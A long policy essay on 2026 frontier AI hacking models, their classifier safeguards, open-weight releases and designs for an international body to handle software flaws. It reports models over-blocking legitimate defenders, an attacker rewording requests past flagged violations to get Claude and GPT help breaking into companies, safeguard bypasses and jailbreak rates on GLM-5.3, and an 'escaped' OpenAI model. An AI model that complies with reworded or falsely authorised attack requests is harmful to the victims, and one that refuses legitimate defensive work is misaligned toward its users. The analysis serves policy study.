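Fable 5's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cyber security, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Another classifier looks for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable 5's answers.

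In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyber attacks, but nobody tried to get around them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets the model to comply with nearly any forbidden request. They found none, but AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it tries to make them slow and costly enough to catch before many people use them. To help with this, it keeps all requests to the model for 30 days. Within days of the launch, Amazon still found the bypass that led to the June directive.

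The safeguards also hinder defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, an Anthropic executive said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first, so the classifiers would divert some legitimate security work. Anthropic says they affect under 5% of sessions, but that average includes users who never ask about security. If one session in fifty were security work and the classifiers diverted all of it, only 2% of sessions would be affected, but every defender would be left with the older model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that customers now depend on a safeguard they don't operate.

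Hugging Face ran into this problem in July, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's escaped model. Its staff asked hosted models to help analyse the attack, but safeguards blocked their requests. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, Aspen Digital reports. Vetting defenders in advance would solve part of this problem, but an organisation that has never needed such a tool may first apply for it during an attack.

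Attackers can lie about what they are doing. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' defences. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Both models were older and less strictly guarded than Fable 5, but no classifier can tell from the words alone whether such a claim is true.

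### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay private, by giving both the same tasks. They find the closed model that did about as well as the best open one and count the months between them.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short exercises, but got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on a simulated company network. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a task would take a person, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling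 every six months*.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, compared models on an index of cyber skill. The best open model scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That puts the matching closed models in March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, which agrees fairly well with Anthropic's own assessment. But GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced. A lag counted to the date of measurement, as Epoch AI's was, keeps growing until the next strong open model comes out.

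In general ability the open models are closer. Epoch AI put that gap at four months in May.

A single figure also leaves out the large difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by scores its maker Z.ai published, GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's browser engine, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the engine with any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. This difference helps defenders, who mostly need to find flaws.

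Open models can already carry out some attacks from start to finish. Kimi K3 completed the attack on AISI's simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

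### The case for releasing quickly

Project Glasswing reached very few of the world's software makers. A published model gives the rest the same tool, often at a lower price. AISI estimated that a long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A volunteer maintainer could afford DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it is the weakest of the three.

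Wide release also keeps a few companies and officials from deciding who may defend themselves. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power while doing little about the weaknesses in software that make attacks so harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes owning an AI from using one on a company's terms. The June directive took Fable 5 away from everyone overnight, but nobody could have taken away a defender's downloaded copy of GLM-5.2.

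Outsiders can examine an open model without its maker's permission. Anthropic could publish an unflattering study of GLM-5.3 without Z.ai's agreement, for example, while researchers needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview. *When guardrails go wrong* argues that this openness makes the technology safer and cites the Hugging Face case as evidence that open models help defence.

Restriction may not last long enough to justify its drawbacks. In the 1990s, advocates of full disclosure and SATAN's developers said that attackers would get the knowledge anyway. If an equally good model will be free to download in half a year, keeping today's model from honest users protects the public for that long at most.

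More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Both Nvidia and Anthropic have a financial interest in the issue, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### The case against

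Attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, while defenders still have to write patches and get people to install them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how much GLM-5.3 helps an attacker during this gap. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before it sends the fixes to users. GLM-5.3 read this code, worked out the flaws being fixed and built web pages that could copy files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October.

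Each attack took up to two days and cost about $1,000, although the researchers spent more than $100,000 in all, mostly on preparation and trial runs. GLM-5.3 could not attack the most recent versions of Firefox using the published repairs alone. It also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched after the researchers reported it. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The Firefox result is still alarming, because the researchers imitated an unsophisticated attacker and no provider of the model refused their requests.

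Defenders respond to flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. According to Aspen Digital, attacks now begin on average less than a day after a flaw becomes public, while the median time to deal fully with one on CISA's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43.

Nobody can take back GLM-5.3's weights now that they have been released. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove them. As a precaution, Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw reported by Anthropic,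 so the delay can't have been long enough to repair many of the listed flaws.

Publishing weights also does badly on authorisation, because it rules out Locke's remedy of taking power back from a holder who betrays a trust. An irreversible decision that affects everyone needs more authority than a company's own judgement, and Z.ai had no more mandate from hospital patients than Anthropic did.

The feared wave of attacks was not yet visible by early October. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted more than a month after the release that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert opposes restrictions on open weights, though in April he said in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a Mythos-level open model was a harder case than earlier scares. The lack of publicly attributed attacks is weak evidence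 that none occurred, because secret attacks can go unnoticed for many months, as Bilge and Dumitras found, and investigators can seldom tell from an exploit which model wrote it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects the main effect to be on ordinary crime, because gangs could run teams of AI agents on their own machines, where no AI company can monitor them.

### When more searching helps the defender

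If everyone gets a better tool, attackers and defenders both find more flaws. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines who gains when both sides put more effort into a conflict. In its model of cyber attacks, more effort favours the attacker while both sides are doing little, and favours the defender once both are doing a lot. Its model of ground invasions shows the same pattern.

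A small example makes the reason clear. A program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender patches every flaw it finds before the attack. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a chance of *p* × (1 − *p*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

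The last column of the table changes one assumption. There, the program's user has installed only four-fifths of the defender's patches.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker gets in, all patches installed | Attacker gets in, four-fifths installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

With poor tools, the attacker rarely finds anything. With middling tools, each side finds about half of the flaws, and the attacker's half nearly always includes something the defender missed. With excellent tools, the defender finds almost all of the flaws, leaving few for the attacker. If both sides run the same model, the defender does better than the table shows, because both tend to find the same flaws.

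The result fails if the flaws don't run out. If programmers add new flaws as fast as the models find old ones, the program stays in the middle of the table. The evidence from Rescorla and Ozment on whether flaws run out was mixed even before AI wrote much of the code. The result also fails for users who patch badly. In the last column, near-perfect searching hardly helps, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the user has left unpatched.

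Attackers and makers must also improve together. If a maker with early access has found 90% of its flaws while attackers can find only 10%, the attackers' chance of getting in is about 10%. A head start can therefore let a maker avoid the high risk in the middle of the table. But a successful attack is almost certain if a maker outside the programme still finds only 10% when attackers download a model that finds 90%. The example supports giving makers a head start, and giving it to many more of them than Anthropic did.

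### Stopping the spread or living with it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want states to stop dangerous AI from spreading, much as they restrict the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced AI chips and help developers protect their weights from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

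These measures work best when the few developers with such models all want to keep them private. An American law that makes Anthropic guard its weights can't stop Z.ai from publishing its own. Controls on chips could make it harder to run a stolen or published model on a large scale, but they would have done little to prevent the Firefox attacks, because the researchers paid companies that host GLM-5.3. Stopping the spread of such models would therefore require an agreement with China, or at least a shared view of which models nobody should publish.

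Uren calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should instead work on ordinary security across government and business, to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly that restrictions on the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. They preferred to make society better able to withstand misuse.

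The Firefox experiment gives the sceptics some support. Firefox's inner defences held until the model found a second flaw, and Chrome's held throughout. Layered protections like these work against any attacker, whatever model they use. But Google and Mozilla have excellent security teams, unlike a small hospital. Organisations that already patch late lack the ordinary defences that the sceptics say will be enough.

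Astral Codex Ten expects open models to lead to serious hacking and governments to then ban them, since governments tend to act after a disaster rather than before one. It would rather give open models a chance than spend political effort on a ban now. Waiting might be tolerable if the first disaster were small. But while a ban imposed afterward would stop the next model, people would still have copies of the one that caused the disaster.

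### What a delay of months buys

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In June Anthropic had judged its filters good enough to sell a Mythos-class model to the public. During a pause on general release, a developer can still use a new model internally or give it to selected customers, and the pause doesn't bind competitors.

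Events in 2026 suggest that a developer can keep such a capability to itself for only weeks if a rival company is close behind, and that about five to seven months pass before anyone can download something similar. GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's capability almost at once. Restricting access might delay a downloadable equivalent by making distillation harder, but probably not by much. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though his employer would gain from blaming it.

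Half a year is a long time for a company with paid programmers to fix flaws, but open-source maintainers had been patching only about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would patch about 90 more during another month of exclusive custody. Paying more people to review and release patches could get far more flaws fixed in the same month.

These patches don't help a hospital whose drug pumps no longer receive updates. The hospital could use the months to replace the pumps or disconnect them from the network, but only if someone tells it how long it has.

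## International bodies as holders, 1946 to 2026

In March 1946, seven months after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, a US State Department committee recommended that no country, including the United States, should control atomic energy on its own. Its report was the first serious plan for an international body to hold a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led its technical advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb.

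### What the atomic authority would have owned

The advisers doubted that inspection alone would be enough. A country enriches uranium for a power station in much the same way as for a bomb, so if governments owned the plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as making isotopes for medicine. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what it was for.

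The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the other governments would see it happen, would still have plants on their own territory, and would have some months before that government could build a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. It added swift punishment for violations and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the authority was working.

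Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban the bomb, all existing bombs would be destroyed within three months, and controls would come afterwards. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Most members of the authority would probably have been friendly to Washington, and without a veto Moscow could not have stopped them from interfering in Soviet industry. In December ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949, so Stalin might have refused any terms.

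*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly treat this failure as a warning, though some have revived the committee's idea of international control. Disagreement over which steps come first would probably recur. Whoever has the best model will want a working system of control before giving anything up, and everyone else will suspect that the system exists to preserve the leader's advantage.

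### Inspecting and sharing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with a smaller task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons. IAEA inspectors count material, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

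Nuclear inspections have failed against determined governments. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s alongside the sites it had declared, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, and inspections are probably part of the reason.

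The IAEA owns a small reserve of reactor fuel, which it has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the reserve, so it has less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could easily afford one alone. Members pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results. An international body that searched software for flaws could copy the funding and the ban on military work, but it would have to wait until makers had patched the flaws before publishing them.

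### Why weights are harder to control than uranium

Nuclear controls work as well as they do because of the material they cover. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large plant and usually months or years. The material is also radioactive, so inspectors can detect a secret site from a few particles of dust. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives inspectors a definite quantity to look for.

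A model's weights are easier to steal undetected than nuclear material. A two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection, and copying it would leave no radioactive dust. The thief would not need to build another model from scratch. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy spread plants around the world so that a thief would get only some of them, but a government that seized one data centre with a complete copy of the weights would have the whole model.

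Training a new model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes many specialised chips, which need buildings and a lot of electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore concentrates on rules for very large training runs, where checking compliance seems relatively feasible. Such rules could slow the development of better models, but they would not contain GLM-5.3, because anyone can already download its weights.

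### Promises about flaws

Diplomats working on cyber security have mostly tried to influence how states behave, rather than create a body to hold anything. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a set of voluntary norms, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. It does not forbid states from keeping secret the flaws their own spies find, and the United States supported it while the NSA was using EternalBlue.

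In February 2017 Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, which would have required governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. An independent organisation, which Smith compared to the IAEA, would have investigated attacks and published evidence about who was responsible. No government turned the proposal into a treaty. The states with the most valuable stockpiles had the most to lose, and none of them could have checked whether the others had given theirs up. In 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies instead promised not to help governments attack innocent people and businesses.

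Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies, such as NSO Group, that sell hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice on how governments should regulate, buy and use such tools. Israel, where NSO is based, did not join the opening declaration. The process was not designed for general-purpose AI, though an AI company that sells a model able to write exploits is arguably in a similar trade. Extending the code to cover these companies would be easier than writing a new agreement, but compliance would still be voluntary.

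### Foreign demands for access

In April 2026 many governments had no access to Mythos Preview, and bank supervisors were among the first to complain. Several European finance officials pressed their American counterparts to share what they knew, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said all relevant institutions should have such technology to keep competition fair (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, wanted EU authorities to ask for access, according to StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic’s Mythos*. Retail Banker International reported that India's payments body tried to get early access together with a few banks.

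Not every government outside the programme objected. Ireland's cyber security centre called the limited release "responsible", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy.

Anthropic reportedly agreed in May to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, about the threats its model posed to banks (Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026)). The arrangement gave the board information about the model but not the model itself. This was of limited use to a bank in Frankfurt, which could learn what kinds of attack to expect but could not use the model to find flaws in its own code.

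The US export directive of 12 June, which forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then showed allies that an agreement with the company might not be enough. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union also had to negotiate with Washington, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026)). More than 100 American and allied cyber security experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions.

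IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the directive was probably a safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, and that it wasn't aimed at Europe. This is plausible, because the models became unavailable in the United States too. But whatever the motive, a European hospital still depends on Washington's decision. Pettit makes this objection to the kind master, whose servants are unfree because they depend on his will even when he treats them well.

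By 10 September the EU agency ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had already received OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The American government could presumably cut off access again. An equivalent of the IAEA's fuel reserve would help. If several countries kept a capable model running on their own computers, a defender who lost access to an American model could use theirs to continue a repair.

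Allies also have something to bargain with. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the supply chain for AI chips. It recommends a coalition that agrees on access and export controls, because the existing export-control groups decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding rules. Such a coalition would have helped Britain in June only if the United States had already promised not to cut off members on its own, or at least to give them notice and reasons.

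### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. By the next day, the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and had added "verification" to the urgent priorities.

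The signatories promised to develop common ways of testing models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public collection. Developers promised to keep a way to shut down models under their control, and to support outside testing where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies would share information about serious cyber incidents and explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

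Common tests would give a small country much better evidence about a model than the developer's own claims. But the declaration doesn't set out who should have access to a dangerous model, or what a developer or government should do with flaws it finds in other people's software. An intelligence agency could keep every flaw it found secret without breaching the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

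Two weeks later, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies must be accountable too, because "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

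At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, Secretary-General Guterres said that somebody was running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A framework agreed by governments would supply some of that consent, but he proposed oversight of whoever has the models and did not ask for the UN to hold one.

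Participants at the Bridgetown summit also suggested that governments, businesses and charities set up regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A software maker in Kenya could use such a pool to run an open model on its own code, without applying to an American company or buying expensive machines.

### How an international holder could work

An international body that wanted to search software for flaws would need a model. If it rented access from an American developer, the US government could cut it off. Training its own model would be slow and very expensive. But it could download GLM-5.3, which has been available since August 2026 and writes exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview did. Because the weights are already public, the body would have to protect only the flaws it found.

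A stronger private model would bring back the problem of safekeeping. The body could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five countries, so that at least three had to agree before anyone could run the model. This would protect a stored copy quite well. But the weights have to be decrypted on a computer before the model can run, and the government of the country where that computer is located could send soldiers to seize it.

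Only the body's own staff should query the model about other people's software. If member governments could do so, an intelligence service could ask for flaws in a rival's telephone network and call it a safety check. Governments, hospitals and consumer groups could nominate software for the staff to search, and a software maker could request a search of its own code after proving ownership.

The maker should receive each finding first, and member governments should not receive the details until a patch exists. Suppose every government office that learns of a flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it, or of passing it to its spies, before the patch is ready. If *n* offices learn of it, the chance that at least one does so is

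1 − 0.98^*n*.

If each government has a 2% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 17% with nine governments, the number on the Dutch list of signatories, and 55% with 40. The 2% is only an assumption, and leaks may not be independent, but if a body told every member about every flaw, some flaws would soon leak.

The flaw in drug pumps used by hospitals in forty countries shows how the rules would work when a finding is valuable to one member's spies.

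1. Several health ministries nominate the pump software, and the staff find the flaw.
2. The staff tell the maker, send a tested patch, and publish a hash of the flaw's description, as Anthropic does.
3. An intelligence agency in a member country has been using the same flaw to read a hostile army's hospital records. Its government asks the body to wait a year.
4. The staff refuse, and record the request.
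5. The maker releases the patch, and hospitals and governments learn of it together.
6. Once most hospitals have installed it, the body publishes the flaw and the government's request.

In the third step, the agency's government learned of the finding even though nobody should have told it. It might have a spy on the staff, or the maker might have warned it. A member could also pressure the director, threaten to withhold its contribution, or arrange for the staff never to search certain products. Publishing the list of nominated software, with reasons for each refusal, would make such an arrangement easier to notice.

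The agency could still keep flaws that it found itself, since it would have no duty to tell the body about them. But the body might find and report many of the same flaws. In the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, a second run of the same model found 82% of the flaws on the agency's list. An international body with a similar model would therefore report most of the agency's easy-to-find flaws without knowing that the agency had them. This is probably the best reason to create such a body, and also a reason for governments with large stockpiles to oppose it. An agency with a better model than the body's would have far fewer of its flaws reported.

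### Ownership, inspection or a clearinghouse

An international body could try to own the capability, inspect whoever has it, or receive findings and pass them on.

| Design | Closest precedent | What the body would hold | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Atomic authority of 1946 | The only lawful copies of powerful models | Recall copies that people have downloaded |
| Inspection | IAEA | Records of training, security and use | Detect flaws that an agency keeps secret |
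| Clearinghouse | CVE list of published flaws | Findings awaiting a patch | Force an agency to submit a flaw |

Exclusive ownership is no longer realistic for models at the level of Mythos Preview. It might still be possible for much stronger ones, if the United States and China agreed to stop their companies from training them privately. That would require at least as much trust as Baruch's plan did.

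Inspectors could check whether a developer guards its weights properly, who has access, and whether it reports flaws as promised. Anthropic's hashes would make some of this easy. But the developer's records would contain unpatched flaws, and an inspector might work for a rival government, so inspectors could review security immediately but see individual findings only after the flaws were patched. Such inspections would have few precedents outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, and only two major ones in other areas of arms control.

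A clearinghouse needs the least agreement, and parts of one already exist. The CVE programme gives each published flaw a number, so that people everywhere know they are discussing the same flaw. The US government pays for it, and when the funding nearly ran out in April 2025, supporters created a non-profit CVE Foundation. *Policy Pulse* judges that no American administration can now end the programme alone. ENISA also has a European database, which was still a trial version in May 2026.

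These lists cover flaws that are already public, so running them requires much less trust than handling secret ones. Their operators also struggle to keep up with the volume. In April 2026 the US standards agency gave up on analysing about 29,000 older entries in its national database, after submissions had risen by 263% since 2020.

A clearinghouse that only collected reports would add to the maintainers' queue, so it should also pay for repairs. If an engineer takes two weeks to repair each serious flaw, one engineer could repair about 25 a year. At $150,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $30 million a year and could repair 5,000 flaws, roughly the number that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November. Some repairs need knowledge that only the original programmers have, so money would not remove the whole backlog. Still, nine governments could easily afford this, and paying for repairs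 doesn't require them to trust one another with a secret.

### Vetoes, delay and immunity

By Buchanan and Keohane's standards, a body with members on every continent would have a better claim to authorisation than Anthropic or the NSA, at least among its members. A small country such as Kenya could have a vote, nominate software and demand reasons in public. Its vote would not guarantee influence, and large donors would probably still have more say over the budget.

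The veto helped to defeat Baruch's plan, but it would do less harm in a clearinghouse that published every software flaw by a deadline unless all members agreed to wait. Any one member could then force disclosure, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to block action. Governments that want to keep flaws secret might refuse to join on these terms. They would have less power to stop the others than holdouts had in 1946, because no member would need to hand over uranium or anything else that only a few states possess.

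Slowness is harder to fix. CERN took almost three years from the first diplomatic conference to its founding, and the IAEA took more than three and a half from President Eisenhower's speech proposing it. Guterres's one-year deadline is shorter, but downloadable models match the best private model after about five to seven months. Once a body exists, it can act quickly if routine reports need no vote. Governments could also expand ENISA or the CVE Foundation now, while they negotiate over anything larger.

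*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organisations such as the UN are often badly suited to including private companies directly, and often oppose it. This is a problem because private companies train the models and maintain much of the software, so a body run only by diplomats would be nearly useless. But companies with a vote could protect their products from embarrassing reports. Instead of a vote, they could have a duty to answer questions from the body's staff and a right to be heard before a report is published.

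Accountability may be the weakest part of any plan for an international holder. UN peacekeepers very probably brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, in an outbreak that killed about 10,000 people, and American courts dismissed the victims' claims because the UN has legal immunity. If an international body lost control of a list of unpatched flaws, a hospital attacked through one of them might also be unable to recover damages. Members could waive the body's immunity for careless handling of flaws, or pay into a fund for victims before the body receives its first report of a flaw.

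Whether to admit autocratic governments depends on what membership includes. A government that hunts dissidents should not receive details of unpatched flaws, but democracies also spy, through agencies like the NSA, so the rule against sharing details early should apply to every member. That rule would make admitting China or Russia less dangerous, and excluding them would leave more of the world's software unsearched for flaws.

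The rule would leave a gap, because China's two-day reporting duty would still apply to a flaw in, say, a Tenda router. The body could reduce the danger by sending Tenda a finished patch with the report and asking it to release the patch the same day.
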